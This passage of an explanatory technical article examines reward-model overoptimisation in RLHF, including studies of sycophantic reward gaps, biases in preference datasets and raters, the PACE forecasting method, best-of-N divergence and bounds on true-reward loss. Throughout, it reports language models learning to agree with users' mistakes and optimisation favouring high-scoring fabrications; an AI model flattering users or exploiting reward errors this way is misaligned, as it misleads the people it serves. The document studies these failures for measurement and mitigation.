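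Shapira and colleagues compared the fine-tuned Llama model with a public version trained further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO version agreed with users' mistakes more often across the full set of prompts. This is weak evidence for the test, because PPO may not have optimised any of the three reward models whose gaps Shapira and colleagues had measured. The PPO model's name suggests that it comes from *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which started from the same Llama model but used its own reward model that scores short segments of text.

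The rise also fits poorly with the test, because most of the measured gaps were negative and counting signs would have predicted a fall over the full set. The rise could come from a minority of prompts with large gaps, from the different reward model, or from some other effect of training, such as longer answers. The segment-trained Llama model of Yin and colleagues gave answers 85% longer than its starting point did on a standard benchmark of chat requests.

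### Instructed answers and ordinary answers

The theorem behind the test concerns answers that the reference policy gives without special instructions. Shapira and colleagues instead used system prompts, standing instructions that a chatbot reads before the user's message, to produce their two groups of answers. One prompt told the model to support the user's stance and never correct it. The other told it to put factual accuracy first and not to yield to pressure.

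This supplies 64 answers of each kind even when the model would almost never give one kind unprompted. Making the groups equal in size does no harm, because the gap compares the groups' averages. But the instructions can change which answers each group contains, and so change the gap.

In the four-answer example, only 5% of the undesired answers under the reference policy are fabrications, and the gap is −1.125. If a developer instructs the model not to answer honestly, and it fabricates half the time and evades half the time, the average score of the undesired answers is 2.5 and the gap is +1.125. The sign changes once fabrications exceed 27.5% of the undesired answers, even though the reward model is the same. But the developer would have found the fabrications almost at once in the instructed sample. Instructed answers are therefore good for finding undesired answers that score highly,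 and less reliable for estimating the gap.

The group with g = 0 can change too. In the theorem, it contains every answer that doesn't agree with the user, including vague or evasive ones, whereas the second system prompt instructs the model to give explicit corrections. The choice of comparison can matter a lot. Sharma and colleagues found that the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2 scored well-written sycophantic answers above bare corrections 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually scored the correction higher, and even for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher only 45% of the time.

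Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also differ in style. An instruction to support the user may produce more encouraging or assertive answers, which a reward model may score higher whatever their content. The study did not control for length or tone, and centring can't remove the effect because it subtracts the same number from both groups' scores. Where the reference policy gives both kinds of answer often enough, a developer can check the gap measured on instructed answers against the gap measured on ordinary ones.

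The gap also depends on the reference policy and the prompts, as well as on the reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a chatbot repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Using the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of N answers from an earlier model made this less common. It became more common during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model. The starting policy, the prompts and the optimisation method all differed, so the experiment can't isolate which was responsible.

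### The same gap in human comparisons

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the comparisons on which developers train the reward model. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one bear directly on the gap, and they call these mixed pairs. For one prompt, let y₁ be an agreeing answer and y₀ a correcting one, each drawn from the reference policy's answers of that kind, and let P(y₁ ≻ y₀) be the probability that an annotator prefers y₁. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

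B = E[log(P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ ≻ y₀)))].

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model has enough data and capacity to fit them perfectly, the proof shows that B equals the mean reward gap, so B is positive exactly when the gap is. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for a pair is the difference between the two scores. Because y₁ and y₀ are drawn independently, the average difference is the difference between the two group averages.

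In the four-answer example, pairing an undesired answer with a correct one gives four kinds of mixed pair. The log-odds that an evasion is preferred are −1 against the brief answer and −2 against the full answer. For a fabrication, they are 4 and 3 respectively. Weighted by how often each pair comes up, the four log-odds average −1.125, which equals the reward gap.

The average win rate is not a substitute for B. Suppose the agreeing answer wins with probability 0.6 in 90% of mixed pairs and with probability 0.01 in the other 10%. The average win rate is 0.54, which looks like a bias towards agreement. But the log-odds are 0.41 and −4.60, so

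B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09.

A few severe defeats outweigh many narrow wins, so weak optimisation makes agreement rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however close the average win rate is to 1, if the rare defeats are severe enough.

But the gap stays negative only very briefly during optimisation. If every correcting answer scores 0, then 90% of the agreeing answers score 0.41 and the rest score −4.60. The exponential reward gap turns positive at about β = 0.1, because the tilt quickly downweights the few terrible agreeing answers and leaves mostly those that score slightly above the corrections. In this case the average win rate predicts what happens beyond the first small step better than B does.

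B is also hard to estimate because it depends on probabilities close to 0 or 1. If ten annotators judge a pair whose true probability is 0.01, about nine times in ten none of them will choose the agreeing answer, and the estimated log-odds will be minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add half a vote to each side. With that correction, the estimated log-odds of the rare pairs in this example average about −2.9 instead of the true −4.6, and the estimate of B is about +0.07, which has the wrong sign. Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so B can't be estimated from them without a model that shares information between pairs.

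### When the reward model fits imperfectly

Real choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues give a case with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting answers, c and d. Annotators prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. B is about 0.32, mostly because annotators prefer b to d so strongly. But b and c are the most common answers, so the comparison between them counts most in fitting the scores, and annotators prefer c, the correcting answer. Under the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, the mean reward gap for agreement is about −0.07.

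They prove that the sign of B is still reliable if B is large enough to absorb the error. Let ε be the average absolute difference, over mixed pairs, between the true probability and the one that the reward model implies, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

The allowance comes from the slope of the log-odds, 1/(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is near 0 or 1. An error of two percentage points hardly changes the implied score difference when p is near one half, but can change it a great deal when p is near 0.01. If ε is 0.02 and every probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the allowance is 0.22, so B has to exceed the log-odds of a 55.5% win rate. If the probabilities can go as low as 0.01, the allowance is 2.02, equivalent to an 88% win rate. The theorem is therefore useful mainly when annotators are divided on nearly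 every pair.

### What preference datasets contain

Sharma and colleagues looked for a bias towards agreement in 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Any single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

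This regression estimates the effect of agreement with the other features held equal, whereas B compares answers without controlling for those features. On a prompt with a false premise, an agreeing answer is usually less truthful, so B can be negative even though people reward agreement for its own sake. This fits the results of Shapira and colleagues, whose reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

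Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public, who choose between two models' answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries and aims to represent diverse values. An AI grader flagged an answer if it failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. Where it flagged only one answer in a pair, the person chose directly for or against inappropriate agreement, and the paper's counts give a win rate for these pairs. The last column of the table gives the paper's own measure for false moral or interpersonal claims, which is the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

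| Dataset | Pairs with one flagged answer | Flagged answer wins | Margin for agreement on false moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 15.2% | 58% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 19.7% | 55% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 13.1% | 50% | −2.3 points |

People favoured the flagged answer slightly in the first two datasets and not at all in the third. These win rates are averages over many prompts, so they can't settle the sign of B on any one prompt, and the answers came from models other than the one a developer would be training. Still, the bias varied greatly with the dataset and the kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when the user was right, as with valid factual claims. They warn that a reward model could still learn from such examples to reward agreement in general.

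### Why raters might prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. Raters may like answers that seem supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and choose the answer that matches it. The second effect should be strongest when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves, because the person who holds the misconception is then also the rater. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such labelling, which they call author-coupled, produces more sycophantic reward models than labelling by independent people.

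Nobody has tested this directly, and the evidence from existing datasets is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own prompts, and its margin on false moral claims is by far the largest in the table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe hh-rlhf's crowdworkers as choosing as if they had written the requests, yet flagged answers win slightly more often in that dataset. The datasets also differ in their prompts, their users and the models that wrote the answers. A proper test would have the people who wrote a set of prompts and a group of independent raters judge the same pairs of answers, and compare B for the two groups.

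Independent raters would not remove the bias entirely. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers an imaginary user's misconceptions and asked them to choose, without internet access, between a convincing sycophantic answer and a correction with an explanation. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. This error comes from gaps in the raters' knowledge, so recruiting more people with the same gaps would not fix it.

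Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human preferences with explicit rules or AI judges, but AI judges can also be biased towards sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted an interpretable reward model to the choices of Gemma, a Google model, which judged answers by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward model still gave it a positive weight. An AI judge's criteria can also affect how sycophantic the trained model becomes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with judges that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than when the judges played down those values. The team had selected values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random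 raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain, for example after long exposure to distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. This source of error is unrelated to the user's beliefs. If a fraction f of the judgements come from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing such an answer by D, the overall probability rises by f · D. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift. With f = 0.2 and D = 0.15, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, and a reward model that fits it exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher than the other. A tilt of β = 5 would then multiply its odds by an extra factor of 1.8.

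Shared working conditions could also correlate raters' errors and make the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. A developer who treated all 1,000 as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for a win rate, so a three-point shift would look nearly significant. The correct standard error is about 7 points, which would make the shift indistinguishable from chance.

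These numbers are illustrations, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state. No one has measured the correlation among people who rate chatbot answers, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who do a different job. One of the proposal's testable predictions is that a rater's preference for validation should grow with exposure to distressing content, but testing it would require records that companies keep private.

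The covariance test on the true reward can also miss an error that all raters share, because developers usually estimate J from human ratings. If those raters have the same bias as the people whose choices trained the reward model, the ratings and the proxy scores contain the same mistake. In the four-answer example, if the fabrication fooled the raters and they gave it a 5, their ratings would be identical to the proxy, and the measured correlation would be 1 even in a sample full of fabrications. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the same problem for the standard check on a reward model, which measures how well it predicts human choices held back from training. If the held-back choices come from the same raters, a reward model that has learned their bias will score better than one that has not.

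## How far the first-order answer holds: curvature and the checked range

The covariance test gives the slope of the true reward at the starting point. In the four-answer example that slope is positive, yet heavy optimisation ruins the policy. A developer planning a particular amount of optimisation needs to know how quickly the early gain fades. Choi and colleagues estimate this with a method called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), which uses human ratings of existing answers to forecast how much quality optimisation will add. Let d be the KL radius, meaning the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the reference policy. The forecast is

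gain in average true reward ≈ A√d + Bd.

A measures how well the proxy agrees with human ratings, and B measures how the gain curves as optimisation continues. Using d instead of β makes the forecast independent of the proxy's units, because doubling every score halves the β needed to reach a given policy but doesn't change how far that policy is from the reference.

### Deriving the two coefficients

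Let C be Cov₀(J, r) and σ the standard deviation of r under the reference policy. The slope of the average true reward at any β is Cov_β(J, r), which starts at C. The slope itself first changes at the rate

M = E₀[(J − E₀[J]) · (r − E₀[r])²],

so the gain is about Cβ + ½Mβ².

The next step is to express β in terms of d. Putting the tilt's formula into the definition of KL divergence gives d = β · E_β[r] − log Z. Its derivative with respect to β is β · Var_β(r), because the other two terms cancel. The variance starts at σ² and first changes at the rate S = E₀[(r − E₀[r])³], which is positive when the proxy has a long upper tail. Integrating β(σ² + Sβ) gives

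d ≈ ½σ²β² + ⅓Sβ³.

KL therefore grows with the square of β at first, which is why a gain proportional to β is proportional to √d. Solving for β gives β ≈ (√2/σ)√d − (2S/3σ⁴)d, and substituting this into the gain gives

A = √2 · C/σ, B = M/σ² − 2CS/(3σ⁴),

with an error of order d^(3/2).

A is the product of √2, the standard deviation of J, and the correlation between J and r. Two proxies equally correlated with J therefore have the same A, but their values of B can be very different.

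The term M/σ² is negative when answers with extreme proxy scores tend to be worse than average. Extreme includes low scores, so bad answers that the proxy correctly scores low also pull B down. The remaining term corrects for measuring optimisation in KL. If the proxy has a long upper tail and agrees with the true reward on average, KL grows faster with the tilt, so a given d allows less tilt and less gain. A long lower tail has the opposite effect. With GPT-4o as the judge of summary coherence, M/σ² was −0.153 and the correction was +0.080, so leaving out the correction would have roughly doubled the size of B.

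A negative B isn't evidence of reward hacking, because a perfect proxy can produce one. In that case, M equals S and C equals σ², so B is S/(3σ²), which is negative whenever quality has a long lower tail. Choi and colleagues take a negative B with a positive A as a sign that the gain is levelling off, and warn against reading it as a forecast of decline.

### The forecast in the four-answer example

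In the example, C is 0.358 and σ is 0.792, so A is about 0.64. M/σ² is −0.84. Fabrications contribute −0.73 to this, evasions −0.43, and full correct answers +0.32. The skewness correction is −0.28, again mostly because of the fabrications, so B is about −1.13.

| β | KL radius d | True gain | A√d alone | A√d + Bd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| 0.35 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.141 | 0.086 |
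| 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.061 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.284 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.86 | −0.542 | 0.592 | −0.374 |

At d = 0.049, near the true peak, the forecast from A alone is almost twice the true gain, and adding B removes most of the error. At d = 0.10, the two-term forecast is about 1.5 times the true gain. The forecast reaches zero at d = 0.32, but the true gain reaches zero at d = 0.20. At d = 0.86, the forecast has the right sign but understates the loss by almost a third. The theorem doesn't guarantee even the sign when d is that large, just as the mean reward gap cannot rule out a later change of sign in the exponential reward gap.

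These figures use the exact reference probabilities. A developer would have only a sample, and the estimate of B would depend heavily on a few answers in it. If the sample has no fabrications, A is 0.98 and B is −0.04, so the forecast at d = 0.049 is 0.216, nearly three times the true gain. At d = 0.86 the forecast is a gain of 0.88, but the policy loses 0.54. Choi and colleagues describe a developer with 300 rated items. In the example, 300 draws contain three fabrications on average, but one sample in five contains at most one. If the other answers come up in their usual proportions, the forecast at d = 0.049 is 0.163 with one fabrication and 0.009 with six.

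### Forecasts against held-out ratings

Choi and colleagues tested PACE on texts that several people had rated. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, each rated by five crowd workers and three experts for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The WMT data are machine translations in which raters marked errors, and the OpenMEVA data are short generated stories. In these tests, one rater's scores were the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores was the true reward. In a further test, GPT-4o's scores for the SummEval summaries were the proxy and the human ratings were the target.

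For each pairing of proxy and target, they estimated A and B on a random 30% of the items. They then tilted the remaining 70% towards high proxy scores and compared the forecast gain in human ratings with the actual gain. They repeated this with 50 random splits. The table gives the results at d = 0.10, the largest radius in the main tests. The units differ between datasets, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

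| Proxy and data | Average actual gain | Average error, A alone | Average error, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater, SummEval | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| One human rater, WMT | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| One human rater, OpenMEVA | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o judge, SummEval | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |

Averaged over many splits, adding B cut the error by 44% on SummEval, 35% on WMT, 29% with the GPT-4o judge and 8% on OpenMEVA. The two-term forecast beat A alone on 56–67% of individual splits on average across five radii up to 0.10, depending on the dataset. Adding B also reduced the average error for each of three public reward models on all four SummEval qualities.

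A forecast based only on how consistent the ratings were did much worse. With the GPT-4o judge, its error was 0.151, more than twice the error from forecasting no gain. Consistent ratings show that people agree about quality, but they don't show that the proxy matches their judgments.

In all four settings, the error from forecasting zero gain equals the average actual gain, so optimisation practically never lowered the human ratings. The tests therefore show that PACE forecasts the size of a gain well, but they don't show whether it would warn of a loss. They also pool texts from many sources, so the coefficients share the weakness of a pooled covariance. A chatbot developer would need to compute them within each prompt.

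### Fitting the whole curve instead

An alternative to two coefficients is to estimate the average human rating at each proxy score and then apply the tilt to that curve. Choi and colleagues tried several ways of fitting it, including isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases, and splines, which are smooth curves. When every method used only the rated 30% of items, isotonic regression did about as well as PACE. On SummEval, the average errors over the five radii were 0.0117 for isotonic regression, 0.0119 for PACE and 0.0128 for the spline. Isotonic regression was significantly better than PACE only on WMT, and by less than 1%. Its advantage was clearer when it also used the unrated items' proxy scores, which reduced its error on SummEval to 0.0091.

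Isotonic regression is a poor choice for detecting misranking, however, because its curve never falls and so can't represent high-scoring bad answers. In the four-answer example, it would merge the full correct answer and the fabrication into one group with an average true reward of 1.87. It would then forecast a gain of 0.50 at β = 1, where the true reward falls by 0.54. A method that allows a falling curve would forecast this example exactly, because each proxy score belongs to only one answer, but only if the sample had enough fabrications to estimate their true reward.

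### Noise, outliers and new data

B is harder to estimate than A because it depends on squares and cubes of the scores. With 30% of the items used for calibration, between a quarter and a half of the confidence intervals for B included zero, depending on the dataset. Using two expert ratings instead of one as the target on SummEval cut the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043. Choi and colleagues also added random noise to the calibration ratings. Including B made the forecast worse than using A alone once the noise was as large as the ordinary spread of the ratings for experts, or half as large as that spread for crowd workers. The sign of B hardly changed under this noise, so a stable sign doesn't guarantee a useful estimate.

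Extreme proxy scores distorted the estimates of B more. After the researchers raised 1% of the proxy scores by eight standard deviations, the new estimates on OpenMEVA had a correlation of −0.11 with the original ones and the same sign only 20% of the time. On SummEval, the correlation was 0.94. Raising human ratings in the same way had little effect on the estimates for any dataset.

For heavy-tailed scores, Choi and colleagues suggest either using a smaller radius or clipping or similarly preprocessing the scores and then estimating again. Clipping is dangerous if training will still use the original scores, because the new estimates can hide the problem. In the four-answer example, capping scores at the 99th percentile lowers the fabrication's score from 5 to 2 and changes the estimates to A = 0.91 and B = −0.07. These estimates are a sound forecast only for a policy trained on the capped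 scores.

The coefficients don't carry over well to new material. With A and B estimated on SummEval, the error on OpenMEVA at d = 0.10 was 0.130, compared with 0.017 after calibration on OpenMEVA. Any change to the proxy other than a shift or positive rescaling of its scores also requires new estimates.

### A test with real training

The forecasts so far were for reweighted texts. Choi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without reinforcement learning against a score. To make the pairs, they used a public reward model, the proxy, to pick the best and worst of eight answers to each of 968 prompts. They used a different reward model as a stand-in for the true reward.

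They evaluated the trained model on 200 new prompts, reweighting 32 fixed answers per prompt by how much more likely training had made each one. The average KL radius was 0.040. The average gain was 0.021, about half the 0.042 that an exponential tilt of the same answers would have achieved at the same radii. This resembles the shortfall already described for PPO and GRPO.

The two-term forecast was off by 0.017 on average, only slightly better than 0.019 for A alone and 0.021 for a forecast of no gain. Both the two-term forecast and A alone were below the tilt's gain, and A alone was closer to it. The negative B moved the forecast towards the trained model's disappointing result, but for the wrong reason, because B describes the tilt's curvature and not the inefficiency of training. The experiment used no human ratings, and it was too small to show how larger training runs would compare.

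### Checking the range

Since the formula holds only near the reference policy, Choi and colleagues pair it with checks on how far a planned tilt moves from that policy. The checks need proxy scores but no human ratings, so a developer can run them on a large unrated sample.

The variance of the proxy reward under the tilted policy should stay fairly steady. As shown above, d grows at the rate β · Var_β(r), so steady variance keeps √d roughly proportional to β. If the variance collapses, the policy has concentrated on a few scores. In the four-answer example, the variance rises from 0.63 at β = 0 to 2.68 at β = 1 as fabrications become common. As a result, d is 0.86 at β = 1, compared with 0.31 if the variance had stayed steady.

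The effective sample size measures how many answers still matter after the tilt. If p(y) is the tilted probability, the fraction of the original sample that effectively remains is

1 / Σ p(y)²/π₀(y).

In the example, the effective sample size is 0.89 of the number of rated answers at β = 0.35 and 0.11 at β = 1. At β = 1, 100 rated answers would therefore give about as much information as 11. On SummEval, at radii up to 0.10, the median effective sample size was 1,338 out of 1,600 items.

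The target radius must also be reachable. As β grows, the tilt concentrates on the items tied for the highest score, so if they make up a fraction q of the pool, d cannot exceed log(1/q). Human ratings on a short scale produce many ties, which can make this limit low. For one SummEval expert's consistency scores, the calibration items in some splits could not reach a radius of 0.10.

All these checks can fail to detect behaviour that is absent from the sample. Without the fabrications, the four-answer sample gives an effective fraction of 0.71 at β = 1 and a radius of 0.20, while the true values are 0.11 and 0.86. A developer relying on the sample would therefore judge a reckless plan to be only moderately aggressive.

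Choi and colleagues recommend the largest radius that passes the checks and keeps the lower confidence limit on the forecast gain above the smallest gain worth having. They have not tested whether these confidence limits are reliable. They examined radii up to 0.10 and do not present that value as a general safe limit.

### How far ordinary optimisation goes

Best-of-N leaves this range almost immediately. When no two answers tie, its radius is the average logarithm, over the selected answers, of the density factor N · U^(N−1), where U is again the reward quantile. U for the selected answer is the largest of N uniform random numbers, and its logarithm averages −1/N. The radius is therefore

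log N − (N − 1)/N.

The radius is 0.193 for N = 2, 0.636 for N = 4 and 1.204 for N = 8. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, trace the formula to earlier work that proved it is an upper bound for a finite set of answers with no tied rewards. Ties lower the radius, to 0.159 for best-of-2 in the four-answer example.

Across 191 pairings of proxy and target and values of N from 2 to 64, Choi and colleagues found only 4 of 2,101 best-of-N policies inside the checked range. All four were best-of-2 policies where at least 85% of the items shared the top score. Developers and researchers usually go much further. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares reward models with N up to 405. This corresponds to a radius of 5, fifty times the checked limit. Of the paper's three reward models, the standard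 Bradley–Terry model gave the highest scores to the answers it selected, but a separate reward model standing in for human preferences rated those answers lowest.

A developer can select more gently by using best-of-2 on a random half of requests and a single draw on the rest, which keeps the radius at about 0.043. Aminian and colleagues study a softer rule that draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β r), instead of always picking the one with the highest r. In their experiments, this reduced overoptimisation, especially when the proxy was poor.

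Even at an allowed radius, PACE's formula may not apply to best-of-N, which tilts by rank rather than by score. In the example, best-of-2 raises the true reward by 0.33, whereas the formula gives 0.08 at the same radius. Policies at similar distances from the reference can also have opposite effects on the true reward: best-of-6, with a radius of 0.79, raises it by 0.58, while a tilt with a radius of 0.86 lowers it by 0.54.

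### Older curves over a wider range

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation cover this wider range. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and recorded the true reward as d grew. With positive constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the gains followed

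best-of-N: a√d − b·d,
reinforcement learning: √d · (a − b · log √d).

The best-of-N curve has the same form as PACE's forecast with a negative B, but the constants have different sources. PACE calculates A and B from the reference policy's answers before any optimisation, and a theorem supports the formula only for small d. Gao and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted the results over the whole range, including the decline. They chose it using N up to 1,000 (d of about 6), then confirmed it with N up to 60,000 (d of about 10). PACE's checked range covers the first hundredth of that distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

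Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the true reward peaked higher and at a larger radius. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their true reward peaked at almost the same radius. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is useful for measuring optimisation within one method but misleading for comparing methods, which agrees with the four-answer example. In their setting, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on true reward as stopping training early.

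*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. A formula in √d and d, like the one for best-of-N, fitted about as well. The two-term form therefore describes several kinds of optimisation, but its constants must be measured for each one.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how the amount of training data for the proxy limits the gain. Its theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy at KL distance d from one that ignores reward can then gain at most s√(2d). This bound equals PACE's A√d for a perfect proxy, and in this idealised case it holds at every radius.

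The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. If a fraction p of answers are relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best choose the highest of about 2pM rewards, which limits the gain to s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Optimising beyond a radius of roughly log(pM) therefore adds little.

The experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any optimisation strength. With noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak across proxy sizes, for both best-of-N and the exponential tilt. More data therefore raises the peak slowly, since √(log M) grows by only about 40% over a 500-fold increase in M.

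A developer can't read a safe stopping point directly from this law, because finding the peak required the true reward at every strength, which developers lack. The theory also assumes the proxy equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it never lowers the true reward on average. The theory therefore bounds the gain from optimising a well-calibrated proxy, but it can't predict the decline caused by a proxy that overrates fabrications.

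## What a measured correlation guarantees

PACE forecasts the true reward only near the reference policy, and its formula can be wrong for best-of-N even there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that covers any policy at any distance, as long as the policy never gives an answer that the reference policy never gives. The bound limits how far the true reward can fall below its starting value, and sometimes it guarantees a gain. It uses the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, the new policy's gain in proxy reward, and the chi-squared divergence between the two policies:

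χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

The sum on the right is the reciprocal of the effective sample fraction, so χ² in the four-answer example is 0.126 at β = 0.35 and 7.73 at β = 1.

### Deriving the bound

Write ρ for the correlation, and σ_J and σ_r for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Let J̃ and r̃ be the rewards in standard units, meaning that we subtract the reference average and divide by the standard deviation. Now split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder:

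r̃ = ρJ̃ + e.

Under the reference policy, e averages zero, has no correlation with J̃, and has variance 1 − ρ². Averaging both sides under the new policy π and rearranging gives

ΔJ/σ_J = (1/ρ) · (Δr/σ_r − E_π[e]),

where ΔJ and Δr are the changes in average true and proxy reward. The new policy's proxy gain is therefore real except for the share that comes from the remainder.

The last step limits that share. Since e averages zero under the reference policy, E_π[e] equals Σ (π(y) − π₀(y)) · e(y). Multiply and divide each term by √π₀(y), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the sum is at most

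√(Σ π₀(y) e(y)²) · √(Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)) = √((1 − ρ²) χ²).

Putting this into the previous equation gives the theorem:

ΔJ/σ_J ≥ (1/ρ) · (Δr/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

The largest gain that can be guaranteed is smaller for a weaker proxy, despite the factor 1/ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain can't exceed σ_J · √χ² · (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ. The last factor is about 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9, 0.33 for 0.6 and 0.15 for 0.3.

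With many prompts, the sums run over prompt-answer pairs, so ρ is a pooled correlation. A pooled covariance can predict the wrong direction of change, but the bound stays valid because a proxy that only distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones can't pass it. A developer can also centre both rewards within each prompt before computing ρ, σ_J and σ_r. This leaves ΔJ and Δr unchanged, so the bound still holds.

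### The bound in the four-answer example

At β = 0.35 the proxy reward rises by 0.263, or 0.332 standard deviations. The remainder can account for at most √(0.644 × 0.126) = 0.285 standard deviations of this rise, which leaves at least 0.047. Dividing 0.047 by ρ = 0.597 and multiplying by σ_J = 0.757 gives a guaranteed gain in J of 0.059.

| β | χ² | Actual change in true reward | Guaranteed change |
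|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | +0.058 | at least +0.040 |
| 0.35 | 0.13 | +0.075 | at least +0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | +0.053 | at least +0.047 |
| 0.7 | 1.41 | −0.068 | no worse than −0.075 |
| 1 | 7.73 | −0.542 | no worse than −0.641 |

The guarantee disappears near β = 0.61, almost exactly where the true reward returns to its starting value. The match is this close because the proxy's only error is in the answer that optimisation amplifies most, which is the case the inequality must cover. Most proxies would not give such a close match.

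The bound is positive when ρ² + k² > 1, where k is (Δr/σ_r)/√χ². The number k is the correlation between an answer's proxy score and the factor by which optimisation multiplies its probability. A developer can compute k without measuring true reward, and then work out how large ρ must be to guarantee a gain. At β = 0.35, k is 0.93, so any ρ above 0.36 is enough. At β = 1, k is 0.62, so ρ must exceed 0.78.

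Because the bound doesn't depend on how a policy was produced, it also covers best-of-N. Best-of-6 and the tilt at β = 1 have similar KL radii, 0.79 and 0.86, but their χ² divergences are 1.68 and 7.73. Best-of-N multiplies no answer's probability by more than N, so its χ² divergence cannot exceed N − 1. For best-of-6, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.15, and the actual gain is 0.58.

KL can't replace χ² in this argument. If optimisation raises a one-in-a-million answer to 1% of the output, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, while χ² is about 100. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty fails for this reason when the proxy's errors have heavy tails.

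### Why closeness in actions isn't enough

A chatbot that answers one prompt makes a single choice. A policy that drives a car or doses a patient makes thousands, and each choice affects the situations that follow. For such tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the bound to the occupancy measure, which is the share of time that a policy spends in situation s taking action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

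The discount factor γ, just below 1, gives later steps less weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A policy's average reward is the sum over all pairs (s, a) of μ(s, a) times the reward for that pair, so the proof above also holds with μ in place of π.

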